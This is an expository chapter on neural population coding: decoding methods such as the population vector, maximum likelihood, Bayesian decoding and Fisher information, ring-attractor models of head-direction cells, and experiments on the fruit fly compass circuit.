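The shape of the tuning curves matters too. *Interpreting Neuronal Population Activity by Reconstruction* (Zhang, Ginzburg and colleagues, 1998) shows that taking the direction of the population vector is equivalent to adding up cosine curves, one per cell, and finding the peak, which suits cells with cosine tuning. Suppose, however, that each of the 36 narrowly tuned cells also fires an average of one stray spike per window, whatever the heading. A stray spike from a cell 90° away deflects the population vector as much as any single spike can, and the typical error rises from about 4.5° to about 14°. Maximum likelihood can in principle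 hold the error to about 6°, because log f_i(s) is almost flat far from a cell's peak, so a stray spike there barely affects the comparison between headings.

The drawback is that this method depends on the noise model. Zhang and colleagues found that the Poisson assumption held only roughly for place cells. The cells fired in bursts and followed a brain rhythm of 4 to 12 cycles per second, neither of which a Poisson model with a steady rate would produce. The assumption was still good enough for decoding the animal's position.

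### Bayesian decoding and the position of a rat

A Bayesian decoder multiplies the likelihood by a prior, P(s), which states how probable each value was before the spikes arrived:

P(s | n) = C · P(s) · Π f_i(s)^{n_i} · exp(−Σ f_i(s))

The constant C makes the probabilities add up to one. The result is a whole distribution, so it shows both the most probable value and how uncertain the estimate is.

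In the example, the likelihood is a bell centred on 86.5° with a variance of σ²/20 = 20 squared degrees. Suppose the animal's last known heading suggests a direction near 100°, give or take 10°, which is a variance of 100. Weighting each centre by the inverse of its variance gives

ŝ = (86.5/20 + 100/100) / (1/20 + 1/100) ≈ 88.8°

with a standard deviation of 4.1° instead of 4.5°. Here the prior helped, but one centred on 60° would have moved the estimate further from the truth.

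Place cells provided an early test of decoding from many cells recorded at once. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton (1993) recorded 73 to 148 hippocampal cells at a time in three rats looking for chocolate pellets in a box. For each second, they compared the cells' firing rates with the average rates at every location and chose the location that matched best. The errors averaged about 5 cm in two rats and 2 cm in the rat with the most recorded cells. These figures make the decoding look somewhat more accurate than it was, because Wilson and McNaughton subtracted about 5 cm for inaccuracy in the camera tracking and took the average rates from the same period that they decoded.

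Zhang and colleagues made a stricter comparison with two rats running around narrow tracks. They measured the place fields in the first half of each session and decoded the second half, again one second at a time. The table gives the average errors, converted from the multiples of the theoretical minimum that they report:

| Method | Rat 1 | Rat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Population vector | 31 cm | 20 cm |
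| Template matching, similar to the 1993 method | 26 cm | 16 cm |
| Bayesian, each window on its own | 19 cm | 6 cm |
| Bayesian, also using the previous position | 7 cm | 4 cm |
| Theoretical minimum | 2.9 cm | 2.1 cm |

For position, the population vector is the average of the place-field centres, weighted by each cell's spike count. If two cells with fields on opposite sides of the maze both fire, the average can fall in the middle, where there is no track. The Bayesian decoder avoids this because its prior, the share of time the rat had spent at each point, is zero there. For the same reason, it could never place the rat off the track, even if the rat had jumped off.

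Using the previous position helped rat 1 much more than rat 2. Most of the large errors came when the animal stopped running, because place cells then fire less and a window may contain hardly any spikes. Ruling out implausible jumps in the decoded position removed many of these errors. But some of the jumps may have been real events in the hippocampus, such as activity related to memory or to planning the next move. A decoder that forces the path to be continuous would hide them.

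### Fisher information

How good could any decoder be? Fisher information answers this for small changes in the variable. It is defined as the average squared slope of the log-likelihood:

I(s) = E[(∂ log P(n | s)/∂s)²]

The Cramér–Rao bound then states that no unbiased estimate can have a variance below 1/I. For independent Poisson cells, the definition becomes

I(s) = Σ f_i′(s)² / f_i(s)

where f_i′ is the slope of the tuning curve. Each cell contributes its squared slope divided by its variance, which for Poisson counts equals the mean. A cell at the peak of its curve therefore contributes nothing, even though it is firing the most.

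For a Gaussian curve the slope is −(s − s_i) f_i(s)/σ², so each cell contributes (s − s_i)² f_i(s)/σ⁴. When the spacing Δ between the curves is small compared with their width, an integral can replace the sum:

I ≈ (A/(Δσ⁴)) ∫ u² exp(−u²/2σ²) du = A√(2π)/(σΔ)

With A = 4, σ = 20° and Δ = 10°, this is about 0.05 per squared degree, so the error of an unbiased decoder is at least 1/√0.05, or about 4.5°.

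Counting spikes gives the same result more simply. The whole group fires an average of Aσ√(2π)/Δ spikes per window, or about 20. Each spike acts like a separate reading of the heading with an error of 20°, and averaging 20 such readings reduces the error to 20°/√20 ≈ 4.5°. The maximum-likelihood estimate in the example was such an average, so it does about as well as any unbiased decoder can. The Bayesian estimate had a smaller spread only because its prior added outside information, which can bias the estimate.

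The error should therefore also shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cells. Zhang and colleagues checked this with the results that Georgopoulos and colleagues had published for up to 475 motor cortex cells. On logarithmic axes, the error fell with a slope of −0.519, close to the predicted −0.5. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Georgopoulos and colleagues had simulated the variation from trial to trial separately for each cell, which excluded any noise that cells share.

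### When narrower tuning helps

In the formula I = A√(2π)/(σΔ), halving the width σ doubles the information I, which lowers the minimum error in the example from 4.5° to 3.2°. Narrower curves look better here only because heading is a single variable.

Suppose instead that the cells encode D variables at once, with bell-shaped curves on a D-dimensional grid. Each spike is still worth 1/σ² of information about each variable. The number of spikes is proportional to the volume that a tuning curve covers, σ^D, so the information about each variable is

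I = A(2π)^{D/2} σ^{D−2} / Δ^D

In 1999, Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski described how the effect of tuning width on information depends on the number of variables encoded. With two variables, width has no effect, as Zhang and colleagues had found for place cells on a flat floor. With three, halving the width halves the information, because each spike carries four times as much but there are only an eighth as many spikes.

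The comparison assumes that the peak rate, the number of cells and the spacing stay the same, and that the curves still overlap. At σ = 3° in the original example, a heading at one cell's peak would fall almost outside its neighbours' curves. The information there would be about 0.04 per squared degree, less than with the 20° curves. The bound also underestimates the error when a window contains only a few spikes, because an occasional large error can then dominate the average.

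### Noise that cells share

The discussion so far has assumed that each cell's noise is independent, in which case enough cells could make the error as small as one likes. But nearby cells in the cortex often receive input from the same sources, so they share some of their noise. Shared noise does not always increase the error. If a cell does not respond to the stimulus but has the same noise as a tuned cell, a decoder can subtract its activity from the tuned cell's and estimate the stimulus more accurately than from the tuned cell alone.

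The harmful kind looks exactly like a change in the stimulus. Suppose that the signal reaching the head-direction cells is itself off by a random amount on each occasion, with variance ε. All the tuning curves then respond to the wrong heading together, and no decoder can tell. To a first approximation, this adds a term to the covariance matrix of the cells' noise:

Σ = Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ

Here Σ₀ is the rest of the noise and f′ is the list of the cells' slopes. The linear Fisher information, f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′, limits what a decoder that takes weighted sums can extract. It works out as

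I = I₀/(1 + εI₀), or equivalently 1/I = 1/I₀ + ε

where I₀ is the information without the added term. The variances simply add. With I₀ = 0.05 and ε = 9 squared degrees, the smallest possible variance is 20 + 9 = 29 squared degrees, and the minimum error rises from 4.5° to about 5.4°. Ten times as many cells would bring it to 3.3°, and no number of cells could bring it below 3°. Neuroscientists call this kind of shared noise information-limiting or differential correlations.

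Theory gives a good reason to expect it. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* points out that the cortex receives its sensory input from a much smaller population of cells and cannot contain more information than that input supplies. The noise in the input travels along the same pathway as the signal, and *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* argues that it must therefore reappear in the cortex as noise that resembles the signal.

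Experiments have found signs of information-limiting correlations. The added term gives any two cells a covariance proportional to the product of their slopes. In *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*, that product significantly predicted how strongly pairs of cells were correlated, although the effect was weaker over longer timescales. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, which tested how well a linear decoder could tell apart two directions of drift, also reported signs of these correlations.

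In the most recent analysis, *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) reached a different conclusion. They reanalysed recordings from the visual cortex of five mice, with about 17,600 to 21,500 cells per mouse. The mice watched gratings tilted between 43° and 47°, with roughly a thousand trials for each degree. The strongest noise overlapped with the signal, but enough of the signal lay in directions with little noise for the information to keep growing as cells were added. In one mouse, the information grew roughly as the number of cells to the power 0.52, so doubling the cells would increase it by about 43%, compared with 100% if the cells were independent.

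Moosavi and colleagues also explain how earlier studies could have mistakenly found a ceiling on information. A curve of the form I₀/(1 + εI₀) can fit data from a limited number of cells very well even if the information never levels off. Keeping only some of the data's dimensions, a common simplification, produced an apparent ceiling in simulations that had none.

Their own conclusion is also an extrapolation, from a pattern fitted to subsets of the recorded cells. They acknowledge that their theory leaves out the ceiling set by the limited information in the retina and the finite number of cells. It seems safest to conclude that shared noise makes the visual cortex highly redundant, and that any ceiling would appear only in populations larger than those recorded so far.

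### Decoding far better than the animal

Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues (2021) made the mouse recordings, from up to 50,000 cells at once in the visual cortex. They showed mice striped images at random angles and decoded the angle from the cells' responses. Janelia's *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* (2021) reports that single cells responded very differently from one trial to the next, but that decoding from the whole population could distinguish rotations as small as 0.3°. That is about a hundred times finer than mice manage in behavioural tests.

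Stringer's explanation is that the information reaches the visual cortex and the limit lies in how other parts of the brain process it. *Neuron populations across layer 2-6 in the mouse visual cortex* interprets the result the same way. If so, most of the precision that the decoder found does not affect the animal's choices.

The size of the gap depends on the comparison. According to Janelia, several other studies found neural precision much closer to behaviour, which Pachitariu attributes to their using fewer cells. The stimuli also matter. In *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination*, Sriram, Li and colleagues (2019) found that single cells in the mouse visual cortex responded reliably to high-contrast images shown for longer, but sparsely and unreliably to images at the threshold of perception. The mice needed less than a tenth of a second to reach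 their best performance. A decoder using longer responses to easy images therefore has an advantage over an animal judging difficult images quickly.

Even so, a hundredfold difference shows that the brain does not necessarily use a value just because it can be decoded. The decoder had a recording of thousands of cells, a computer to find the best weights, and many trials labelled with the correct angle. Cells elsewhere in the brain may have none of these. They might receive input from only some of the recorded cells, or combine it using weights that suit other tasks.

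Timing provides slightly better evidence that the brain uses the population vector. In the motor cortex, Georgopoulos and colleagues found that the vector pointed in the direction of the coming movement about 160 milliseconds before the arm moved. This rules out the objection that the signal comes too late to help cause the movement, but it does not show that the muscles depend on the signal.

If a decoder fails to recover a value, the cells may still carry information about it. Zhang and colleagues counted spikes over one second and ignored when each spike occurred within the hippocampal rhythm, so their decoder missed the additional information that this timing carries about the rat's position.

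### Known variables and linear readouts

All of these methods are supervised, in that researchers must know the variable before decoding starts. The population vector requires each cell's preferred value, and the other two methods require its whole tuning curve. Researchers obtain both by recording responses while they know the variable's true value. A decoder for position therefore won't reveal that the same cells might also encode, for example, the time since the last reward. Finding an unknown variable takes other methods, such as looking for a ring in the population's activity.

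The measured curves can also go out of date. When Zhang and colleagues fitted their decoder to one three-minute block and tested it on others, the errors tended to grow with the time between blocks. Bayones and colleagues describe some working-memory tasks in which the activity pattern representing a remembered stimulus changes while the animal waits. A decoder fitted at the start of the wait may then fail by the end.

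A linear readout avoids measuring each cell's tuning curve. It estimates the variable as a weighted sum of the cells' activity, w · x, with weights w fitted to labelled examples, much like the probes researchers fit to language models. It still needs the labels, and it leaves open how much a good fit reveals about the cells.

Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026), in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, address this with a quantity that they call regression capacity. They divide the variable into P levels, with a label y for each. All the responses to one level form a cloud of points, spread out by noise and by everything else that varies, such as the background of an image. The readout succeeds if one set of weights puts every point in every cloud within a tolerance t of its label:

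|w · x − y| ≤ t

Capacity is the largest ratio of levels to cells, P/N, at which such weights still exist. If each cloud is a single point and the tolerance is zero, the capacity is 1, so with at least as many cells as levels, a weighted sum can usually match any labels exactly, even scrambled ones. A perfect fit to a few averaged responses is therefore no evidence that the cells encode the variable, and the decoder has to be tested on responses it was not fitted to.

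Larger clouds, and clouds that spread in more directions, lower the capacity. Fisher information describes how well a decoder can separate neighbouring values given the noise, while capacity also accounts for large variation from unrelated features, without assuming that this variation is Gaussian or Poisson. For real recordings, Slatton and colleagues randomly reduce the activity to fewer dimensions and find the smallest number, N_crit, that leaves at least an even chance that a suitable readout exists. The capacity is P/N_crit, and N_crit is roughly the number of cells that a downstream reader would need.

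They applied this to recordings from macaques looking at objects that varied in size and position against changing backgrounds. They split each variable into five levels, with 15 images per level. A linear readout needed fewer dimensions in area V4 than in the raw pixels, and fewer still in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing. Conventional decoders had already shown the same ordering.

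## Ring-attractor theory: describing many cells by one variable

Head-direction cells keep signalling a heading in the dark. Ring-attractor theory explains this by the connections between the cells. In a ring attractor, cells excite and inhibit each other through recurrent connections, and the network's stable activity patterns form a circle. Each pattern is a bump of activity centred on one angle, so this one angle describes the state of all the cells.

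### How a bump forms

Suppose N cells sit around a circle in order of their preferred directions θ_i. The order is only a way of labelling them and need not match their positions in the brain. A standard model of their activity is

τ du_i/dt = −u_i + (1/N) Σ_j w(θ_i − θ_j) φ(u_j) + I

Here u_i is the total input to cell i, and φ converts input into a firing rate. In the simplest version, φ is zero for negative inputs and equal to the input otherwise. The connection from cell j to cell i has strength w, and I is a constant input to every cell. The −u_i term makes u_i decay over a time τ unless the other terms sustain it.

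The strength w depends only on the difference between two cells' preferred directions. It is positive for similar directions and negative for the rest. Active neighbours therefore sustain each other, while inhibition silences the cells further away.

The bump can sit at any angle because the connections look the same from every point on the circle. If a bump at 90° is stable, rotating the whole pattern by 10° gives another stable bump. Chen, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, describe the general principle that when a network has a continuous symmetry, one stable pattern generates a family of them. With a finite number of cells, this argument strictly covers only rotations by a whole number of cells.

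### The cosine case

The mathematics is simplest when the connections follow a cosine:

w(θ_i − θ_j) = J₀ + J₁ cos(θ_i − θ_j)

J₀ is negative and sets the overall inhibition. J₁ is positive and sets how strongly the connections depend on the difference in preference. Because cos(θ_i − θ_j) = cos θ_i cos θ_j + sin θ_i sin θ_j, the sum over all the other cells separates into a few averages, and the recurrent input to cell i becomes

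J₀ r̄ + J₁ R cos(θ_i − ψ)

where r̄ is the mean firing rate. R and ψ are the length and direction of the average of (cos θ_j, sin θ_j), with each cell weighted by its firing rate. Together they form the first Fourier component of the activity, which is just the population vector from the previous section divided by N. However many cells there are, each one is affected by the others only through r̄, R and ψ.

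Any part of the activity with a different shape gets no support from the connections and fades within a few multiples of τ. What remains is

u_i = a₀ + a₁ cos(θ_i − ψ)

A network of 100 cells has 10,000 connections, counting each cell's connection to itself. Two parameters, J₀ and J₁, specify all the connections, and three variables, a₀, a₁ and ψ, describe the network's state.

Whether a bump forms depends on J₁. While every cell is active, R equals a₁/2, so

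τ da₁/dt = (J₁/2 − 1) a₁

If J₁ is below 2, any unevenness in the activity dies away. If it is above 2, a small unevenness grows until the cells on the far side of the ring fall silent. For cells whose firing rises with slope β, the equivalent condition is that the tuned part of the connections must exceed 2/β (Ben-Yishai, Lev Bar-Or and Sompolinsky, 1995, *Theory of orientation tuning in visual cortex*).

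For example, take J₀ = −2, J₁ = 4 and I = 1, so that cells excite each other if their preferences differ by less than 60°. The network settles at u_i = 1.57 cos(θ_i − ψ), with half of the cells active. The mean rate is 0.5 and R is 0.393, so the total input to each cell is

−2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.393 cos(θ_i − ψ) + 1 = 1.57 cos(θ_i − ψ)

The bump reproduces itself exactly, and nothing in the calculation fixes ψ.

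The width of the bump depends only on J₁. If θ_c is the distance from the peak to the edge of the active region, in radians, then θ_c − ½ sin 2θ_c = 2π/J₁. The active region covers 180° of the ring when J₁ = 4 and about 113° when J₁ = 12. Doubling the constant input I makes the bump twice as high but no wider.

### Orientation tuning

Ben-Yishai and colleagues valued this last property most because they wanted to explain why contrast affects the height of orientation tuning curves but not their width. Their model has the same form, with angles doubled because orientation repeats every 180°. The visual input, which can be almost untuned, selects the bump's angle, and connections within the cortex determine its width.

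When the input varied by only about 1% either way across orientations, the model's tuning curves had a half-width of 30°, which did not change as contrast increased. Simple cells in cats have the same average half-width, but Ben-Yishai and colleagues chose the connection strengths to produce it, so the match does not test the model. Better evidence comes from the comparison with versions of the model without tuned connections, in which the width changed strongly with contrast.

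The model also predicts that if the image suddenly turns by 60°, the bump will travel through the orientations in between, at 200 to 400° per second for one set of parameters. If the connections provide only uniform inhibition, the old bump should instead fade while a new one grows, and the cells in between should stay silent.

*Stochastic neural field model of stimulus-dependent variability in cortical neurons* explains that researchers disagree about how much recurrent connections shape orientation tuning. *Mean-field analysis of orientation selectivity in inhibition-dominated networks of spiking neurons* objects that experiments have not found the gradual sharpening that such models predict, and that the visual cortex of rodents has no apparent bias towards connections between similarly tuned cells. Head direction is a more natural application of the theory, because the network has to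 hold a value when no input supplies it.

### Moving the bump

To follow a turning head, the bump has to move at a speed proportional to the speed of the turn. Kechen Zhang (1996) showed how a slight asymmetry in the connections can do this. The connections become

w(θ) − γ w′(θ)

where w′ is the slope of the symmetric pattern and γ is proportional to turning speed. For small γ, this is nearly the original pattern shifted by an angle γ, so each cell gives its strongest excitation to cells slightly ahead of it.

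A stationary bump U(θ) is equal to the input that it generates, so its slope U′ is equal to the input that it would generate through the connections w′. The asymmetric part therefore adds −γU′ to the cells' input. A bump that moves at speed dψ/dt without changing shape changes by −U′ dψ/dt per unit of time. Putting these into the network equation gives

dψ/dt = γ/τ

With τ = 0.1 seconds, following a turn of 90° per second requires a shift of 9°. Since the bump's speed is proportional to the head's speed, the network integrates velocity, and the bump's position is the sum of all the turns so far.

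Connections in the brain presumably do not change strength every time the animal turns, so a common proposal adds two side rings, which copy the bump and send it back to the main ring shifted by δ in opposite directions. One side ring becomes more active during left turns and the other during right turns. For cosine connections, the difference between the two shifted patterns is cos(θ − δ) − cos(θ + δ) = 2 sin δ sin θ, which is the asymmetric shape required.

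Integration also accumulates errors. If the bump moves 5% too fast, it will be 18° off after one full turn. A landmark can correct this by providing an input I₁ cos(θ_i − s) that peaks at the true heading s. In the cosine model, with the head still, the angle then follows

dψ/dt = (I₁/τa₁) sin(s − ψ)

which pulls the bump towards s, faster for a stronger landmark input.

### Drift

The connections restore the bump's height and width when noise changes them, but nothing pushes the bump back when noise moves it around the ring, because all angles are equally stable. The angle therefore takes a random walk, and the variance of the error grows in proportion to time. An error that is typically 5° after 10 seconds will be about 10° after 40 seconds. Adding cells slows this drift because their independent noise partly averages out.

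This drift is also a source of the information-limiting noise described in the previous section, because a wandering bump looks just like a changing stimulus. Ben-Yishai and colleagues derived the resulting correlations. The responses of two cells tend to rise and fall together if both cells prefer angles on the same side of the stimulus, and to change in opposite directions if the stimulus lies between their preferred angles.

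Uneven connections cause a different kind of drift, towards particular angles. A small error of size ε in the connections replaces dψ/dt = 0 with

dψ/dt = ε g(ψ)

where g depends on the pattern of the errors. The bump can now rest only where g is zero, and only half of those angles are stable, because g has to push the bump back from both sides. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, added random errors to the connections of a model ring of six cells. The circle of resting states collapsed to between 2 and 12 isolated points, at most six of them stable. The number depended on the pattern of the errors, not on their size, so making the errors smaller slowed the drift without adding stable angles.

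### Rings with only a few cells

*Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (Noorman, Hulse and colleagues, 2024) showed that four cells are enough for a ring attractor if they have cosine connections of the right strength. Theorists had long assumed that a ring attractor needs many cells, because a bump on a small ring should slip towards a few favoured angles. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues started from the fruit fly, whose heading circuit is very small yet seems to hold headings accurately.

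We can check this by hand with the parameters used above. Let the four cells prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and let the bump lie between the first two, so that only those cells are active. Their inputs are

u₁ = (2r₁ − 2r₂)/4 + 1 and u₂ = (2r₂ − 2r₁)/4 + 1

For the state to persist, each input must equal the cell's firing rate, which happens whenever r₁ + r₂ = 2. A heading of 30°, for example, corresponds to r₁ = 1.27 and r₂ = 0.73. As the heading changes from 0° to 90°, the state moves along a straight line from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Beyond 90°, the next pair of cells represents the heading. The full path is a square, and the network can rest at any point on it.

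The strength has to be exact. The difference between the two rates obeys

τ d(r₁ − r₂)/dt = (J₁/4 − 1)(r₁ − r₂)

If J₁ is 10% too high, the difference grows until the bump reaches one of the four preferred directions. If it is 10% too low, the difference shrinks until the bump sits halfway between two of them. With τ = 0.1 seconds, either change takes on the order of a second.

Noorman and colleagues found that a ring of N cells has N − 3 values of the strength J₁ at which the bump can rest anywhere. For six cells, these are 2.4, 4 and 12. At strengths between these values, the bump drifts, and the network also fails to follow slow turns because a weak velocity signal cannot push the bump out of the angle where it rests. By their formula, a six-cell ring with J₁ = 3 would fail to follow turns slower than about 37° per second. At twice that speed, the bump would keep moving, but three times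 as fast at some angles as at others.

Larger rings can tolerate less precise connection strengths. In a ring of 100 cells, the next suitable strength below 4 is 3.85, so the actual strength is never far from a suitable one. With a strength midway between those two, the ring would fail to follow only turns slower than about 0.2° per second. In simulations by Noorman and colleagues, robustness to noise also increased in proportion to the number of cells. Small rings can therefore match large ones in principle, but they need much more precise connections and less noise. Random variation in connections from cell to cell still impairs large rings.

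### Why an imperfect ring can still work

No biological network will have perfectly tuned connections, so a true ring attractor probably does not exist in any brain. Ságodi and colleagues argue that the theory survives this objection. A small error in the connections destroys the circle of resting states but leaves a closed loop close to it. Activity off the loop still returns to it quickly, and activity on the loop moves along it slowly, at a speed proportional to the size of the error.

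This follows from a general theorem about dynamical systems, provided the error is small and the original network pulls activity back to the ring strongly enough. Conversely, if activity moves slowly everywhere on such a loop, a correspondingly small change to the network would turn the loop into an exact attractor.

Whether the ring describes behaviour well depends on how far the bump drifts in the time the animal has to remember. If the bump never drifts faster than 0.1° per second, it will be off by at most 3° after 30 seconds, even if it would eventually settle at one of only three angles. The ring is then a good description over half a minute but not over an hour.

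*Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports that some artificial networks trained to remember continuous values also end up with near-attractors. Even a good approximation may be fragile. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes networks trained on the fly's wiring as "knife-edge" attractors, because a uniform change in their connection strengths would upset the balance.

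### Two variables

A sheet of cells can represent two variables in the same way. If each variable is circular, joining the left edge of the sheet to the right makes a tube, and joining the ends of the tube makes a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The connections can again be cosines:

w = J₀ + (J₁/2)(cos Δ₁ + cos Δ₂)

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between two cells' preferences for each variable. By the same argument as before, the recurrent input depends only on the mean activity and on the size and angle of one Fourier component per variable. Noorman and colleagues simulated a torus with just 16 cells and found a connection strength at which bumps started at 100 different positions barely moved.

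When an animal walks far enough in one direction, the bump returns to the cells where it began, even though the animal's position on the floor is not circular. Each cell therefore fires at regularly spaced places, as grid cells do in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus.

The repetition makes position ambiguous, but several networks with different spacings can resolve the ambiguity. On a straight track, a ring that repeats every 3 metres and another that repeats every 4 metres return to the same combination of states only every 12 metres. Blair, Wu and Cong (2014) point out in *Oscillatory neurocomputing with ring attractors* that small errors in the rings can make the decoded position jump a long way. If the 3-metre ring is half a metre ahead and the 4-metre ring is half a metre behind, the decoded position is 3.5 metres from the true one.

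Rings with only a few stable angles each can represent many values when combined. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) treats such rings as the digits of a single counter. For example, rings with 3, 5 and 7 stable angles could together distinguish 105 values.

Errors limit integration in two dimensions too. *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* reports that even large networks without noise track position with only finite accuracy, and that noisy ones remain accurate for roughly 1 to 10 minutes. Si, Romani and Tsodyks (2014), in *Continuous Attractor Network Model for Conjunctive Position-by-Velocity Tuning of Grid Cells*, found that their model integrated robustly even with random changes to its connections.

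### What the short description covers and omits

For a ring of 100 cells with cosine connections, the theory replaces the following:

| | Cell by cell | As a ring |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 10,000 strengths | J₀ and J₁ |
| Permitted resting states | A list of 100 firing rates for each | One angle, ψ |
| Update during a turn | 100 coupled equations | dψ/dt = γ/τ |

The restriction on resting states is the strongest of these, because it rules out nearly all the firing patterns that 100 cells could produce. Blair and colleagues note that the vast majority of patterns lie off the ring and encode nothing. A network that could hold two bumps, or bumps of several widths, would not fit the description.

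The theory fixes the cells' preferred directions relative to one another, but not relative to the world. This fits the observation that preferred directions usually rotate together when a landmark moves. The ring equation does not explain the inputs that determine which bump position represents north, or any inputs that tune the same cells to place, speed or reward.

It also leaves out how individual cells vary. If the connections depend only on differences in preference, every cell should have a tuning curve of the same shape and height. *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location* explains why this holds for shape. But the cells that Taube and colleagues recorded had very different peak rates. Clark, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Symmetries and continuous attractors in disordered neural circuits*, likewise contrast the symmetry that the models require with its apparent absence in recordings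 from mammals.

A network can have irregular connections and still be a ring attractor. If we replace one cell with two copies that receive the same input and divide its output unequally between them, the connections look uneven but the rest of the network behaves exactly as before. *Emergent tuning heterogeneity in cortical circuits is sensitive to cellular neuronal dynamics* (2025) describes irregularity statistically, using four variables to give both the average response in a cosine network and how much cells vary around it. These variables do not give the peak of any particular cell's tuning curve, which a decoder such as maximum likelihood needs.

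A bump that follows the heading is not enough to show that the cells form a ring attractor. Unconnected cells would produce the same bump, and the same circle of activity patterns, if each received input tuned to its own direction. Researchers can tell the two apart by removing that input or pushing the activity away from the circle. A ring attractor keeps a bump when the input stops and restores the bump's shape after a push, while unconnected cells do neither.

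## Experiments testing ring attractors in flies and rodents

Three predictions distinguish a ring attractor from unconnected cells driven only by sensory input. The bump of activity should persist without sensory cues to direction. Cells with similar preferred directions should keep firing together in every condition, even in sleep, because their connections stay the same. If an external input moves the bump to a new angle and then stops, the bump should stay there with its usual height and width.

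Researchers can test ring attractors most directly in fruit flies, because the flies' compass cells form an actual ring in the brain. In mammals, as Noorman and colleagues note, nobody has yet been able to measure how head-direction cells connect to each other, so most of the evidence is about how the cells fire.

### A moving bump in the fly

The fly's compass cells, E-PG neurons, extend their dendrites into the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the centre of the brain. Each neuron occupies one wedge of about 22.5°. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) held flies' heads still under a microscope while they walked on a floating ball, inside a display that moved as they turned. The neurons contained a protein that glows when they are active, which made the whole population visible at once.

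As a fly turned relative to a bright stripe, a single bump of activity about 82° wide moved around the ring. A more complex scene produced a bump of about the same width, and a scene with two identical stripes still produced only one. If the activity were a map of the visual scene, it would have looked different in each case. The angle between the bump and the stripe varied from fly to fly, as the theory allows.

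The bump also followed the fly's turns in complete darkness, although errors built up. A fly standing still in the dark is a stricter test, because it has neither landmarks nor movement to go by. Seelig and Jayaraman compared the bump's position before and after 499 such pauses, which lasted 6.7 seconds on average and sometimes more than 30. The average change was only about 1°, but the standard deviation was 44°, so the memory was unbiased but imprecise. Some of this spread may have arisen because a dim bump is hard to locate.

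The protein's glow fades in well under a second, so it cannot explain a 30-second memory. But cells can sometimes keep themselves active without input from their neighbours. Seelig and Jayaraman acknowledged this alternative, and the connections between the cells were not yet known.

### Replacing the bump with light

In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) used a laser to activate E-PG neurons in one part of the ring. A new bump of activity formed there while the old one faded away. After the stimulation ended, the new bump settled at a normal height, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away.

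The theory predicts this for a pushed bump. It is hard to explain if each cell sustains its own activity, because nothing would then make the old bump disappear. But a strong bump might also block the sensory input to the rest of the ring, so Kim and colleagues stimulated two places at once, one at a fixed power and the other at increasing power. Above a certain power, the second bump always suppressed the first, which suggests that the cells suppress each other.

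A ring attractor needs more than mutual suppression. In a simple winner-take-all circuit, cells compete but neighbours do not support one another, so the bump should sometimes vanish and reappear somewhere distant. In the dark, the flies' bump instead drifted gradually through neighbouring wedges.

Kim and colleagues also used sudden shifts to infer the shape of the connections. The bump usually flowed through the intermediate angles when a visual pattern shifted a short way, and tended to jump when the pattern shifted a long way. They compared the cosine connections of the previous section with a model that combines narrow excitation and uniform inhibition. Longer jumps need stronger input in the cosine model, while the input needed in the narrow model doesn't depend on distance. The laser power needed for jumps of 90° and 180° did not differ significantly, which is weak evidence for the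 narrow model. Stronger evidence is that both jumps needed less input than the cosine model predicted.

These flies were tethered while flying, and in darkness their bump moved, on average, independently of their attempts to turn. Kim and colleagues suggest that the tether deprived the flies of feedback from the halteres, small organs that sense rotation. The experiment therefore tests whether the bump persists, but the evidence that the bump integrates turns comes from walking flies.

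More recent experiments have changed the sensory cues instead of stimulating the cells. A 2025 study of walking flies, *Multimodal cue integration and learning in a neural representation of head direction*, found that the bump's width and height depend on how salient and familiar a cue is. A ring-attractor model could reproduce the results if the synapses that bring in sensory information change quickly with experience. The bump's shape therefore depends on more than the connections among the compass cells. This fast learning lets the fly give more weight to reliable cues, but it makes the bump's relation to the outside world less stable. Chen and colleagues also describe how the bump may follow a cue only partly, jump or become unstable when visual and self-motion cues conflict.

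### The wiring of the fly compass

Turner-Evans, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *The neuroanatomical ultrastructure and function of a biological ring attractor*, traced the compass circuit in electron-microscope images of a fly's brain. They found the main parts that ring attractor theory requires. E-PG neurons in the same wedge form synapses with one another, which provides local excitation. Δ7 neurons receive input from a broad range of E-PG neurons and inhibit those with distant preferred headings.

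A third type, the P-EN neurons, resembles the side rings that theorists proposed for moving the bump. They receive input from E-PG neurons at one heading and send output to those at a slightly different heading. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes how turning signals, carried by a second population of cells, move the bump in darkness through a recurrent circuit of this kind.

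The anatomy does not settle the dispute about the shape of the connections. When Turner-Evans and colleagues imaged both cell types at once, Δ7 activity peaked 180° away from the E-PG bump, so this inhibition is strongest opposite the bump rather than uniform, which is closer to the cosine model. *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit* also favours that model. It proves that a sinusoidal activity pattern resists noise best among those that can encode direction in such a circuit, provided that the connections are also sinusoidal, and it finds that the wiring of flies and locusts is consistent with this. However, the laser experiments measured the combined effect of all pathways, while anatomists count synapses without knowing the strength of each. Turner-Evans and colleagues also could not see electrical synapses and identified only about 60% of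 the traced neurons' inputs in the two main regions.

They also tested whether the E-PG neurons help to create the bump or only copy a heading computed elsewhere. They gave these neurons a protein that blocks their synaptic output when the fly is warm. If the neurons only copied the heading, their bump should have survived the block. Instead, it disappeared. When the fly turned, activity rose across the whole ellipsoid body and soon fell again.

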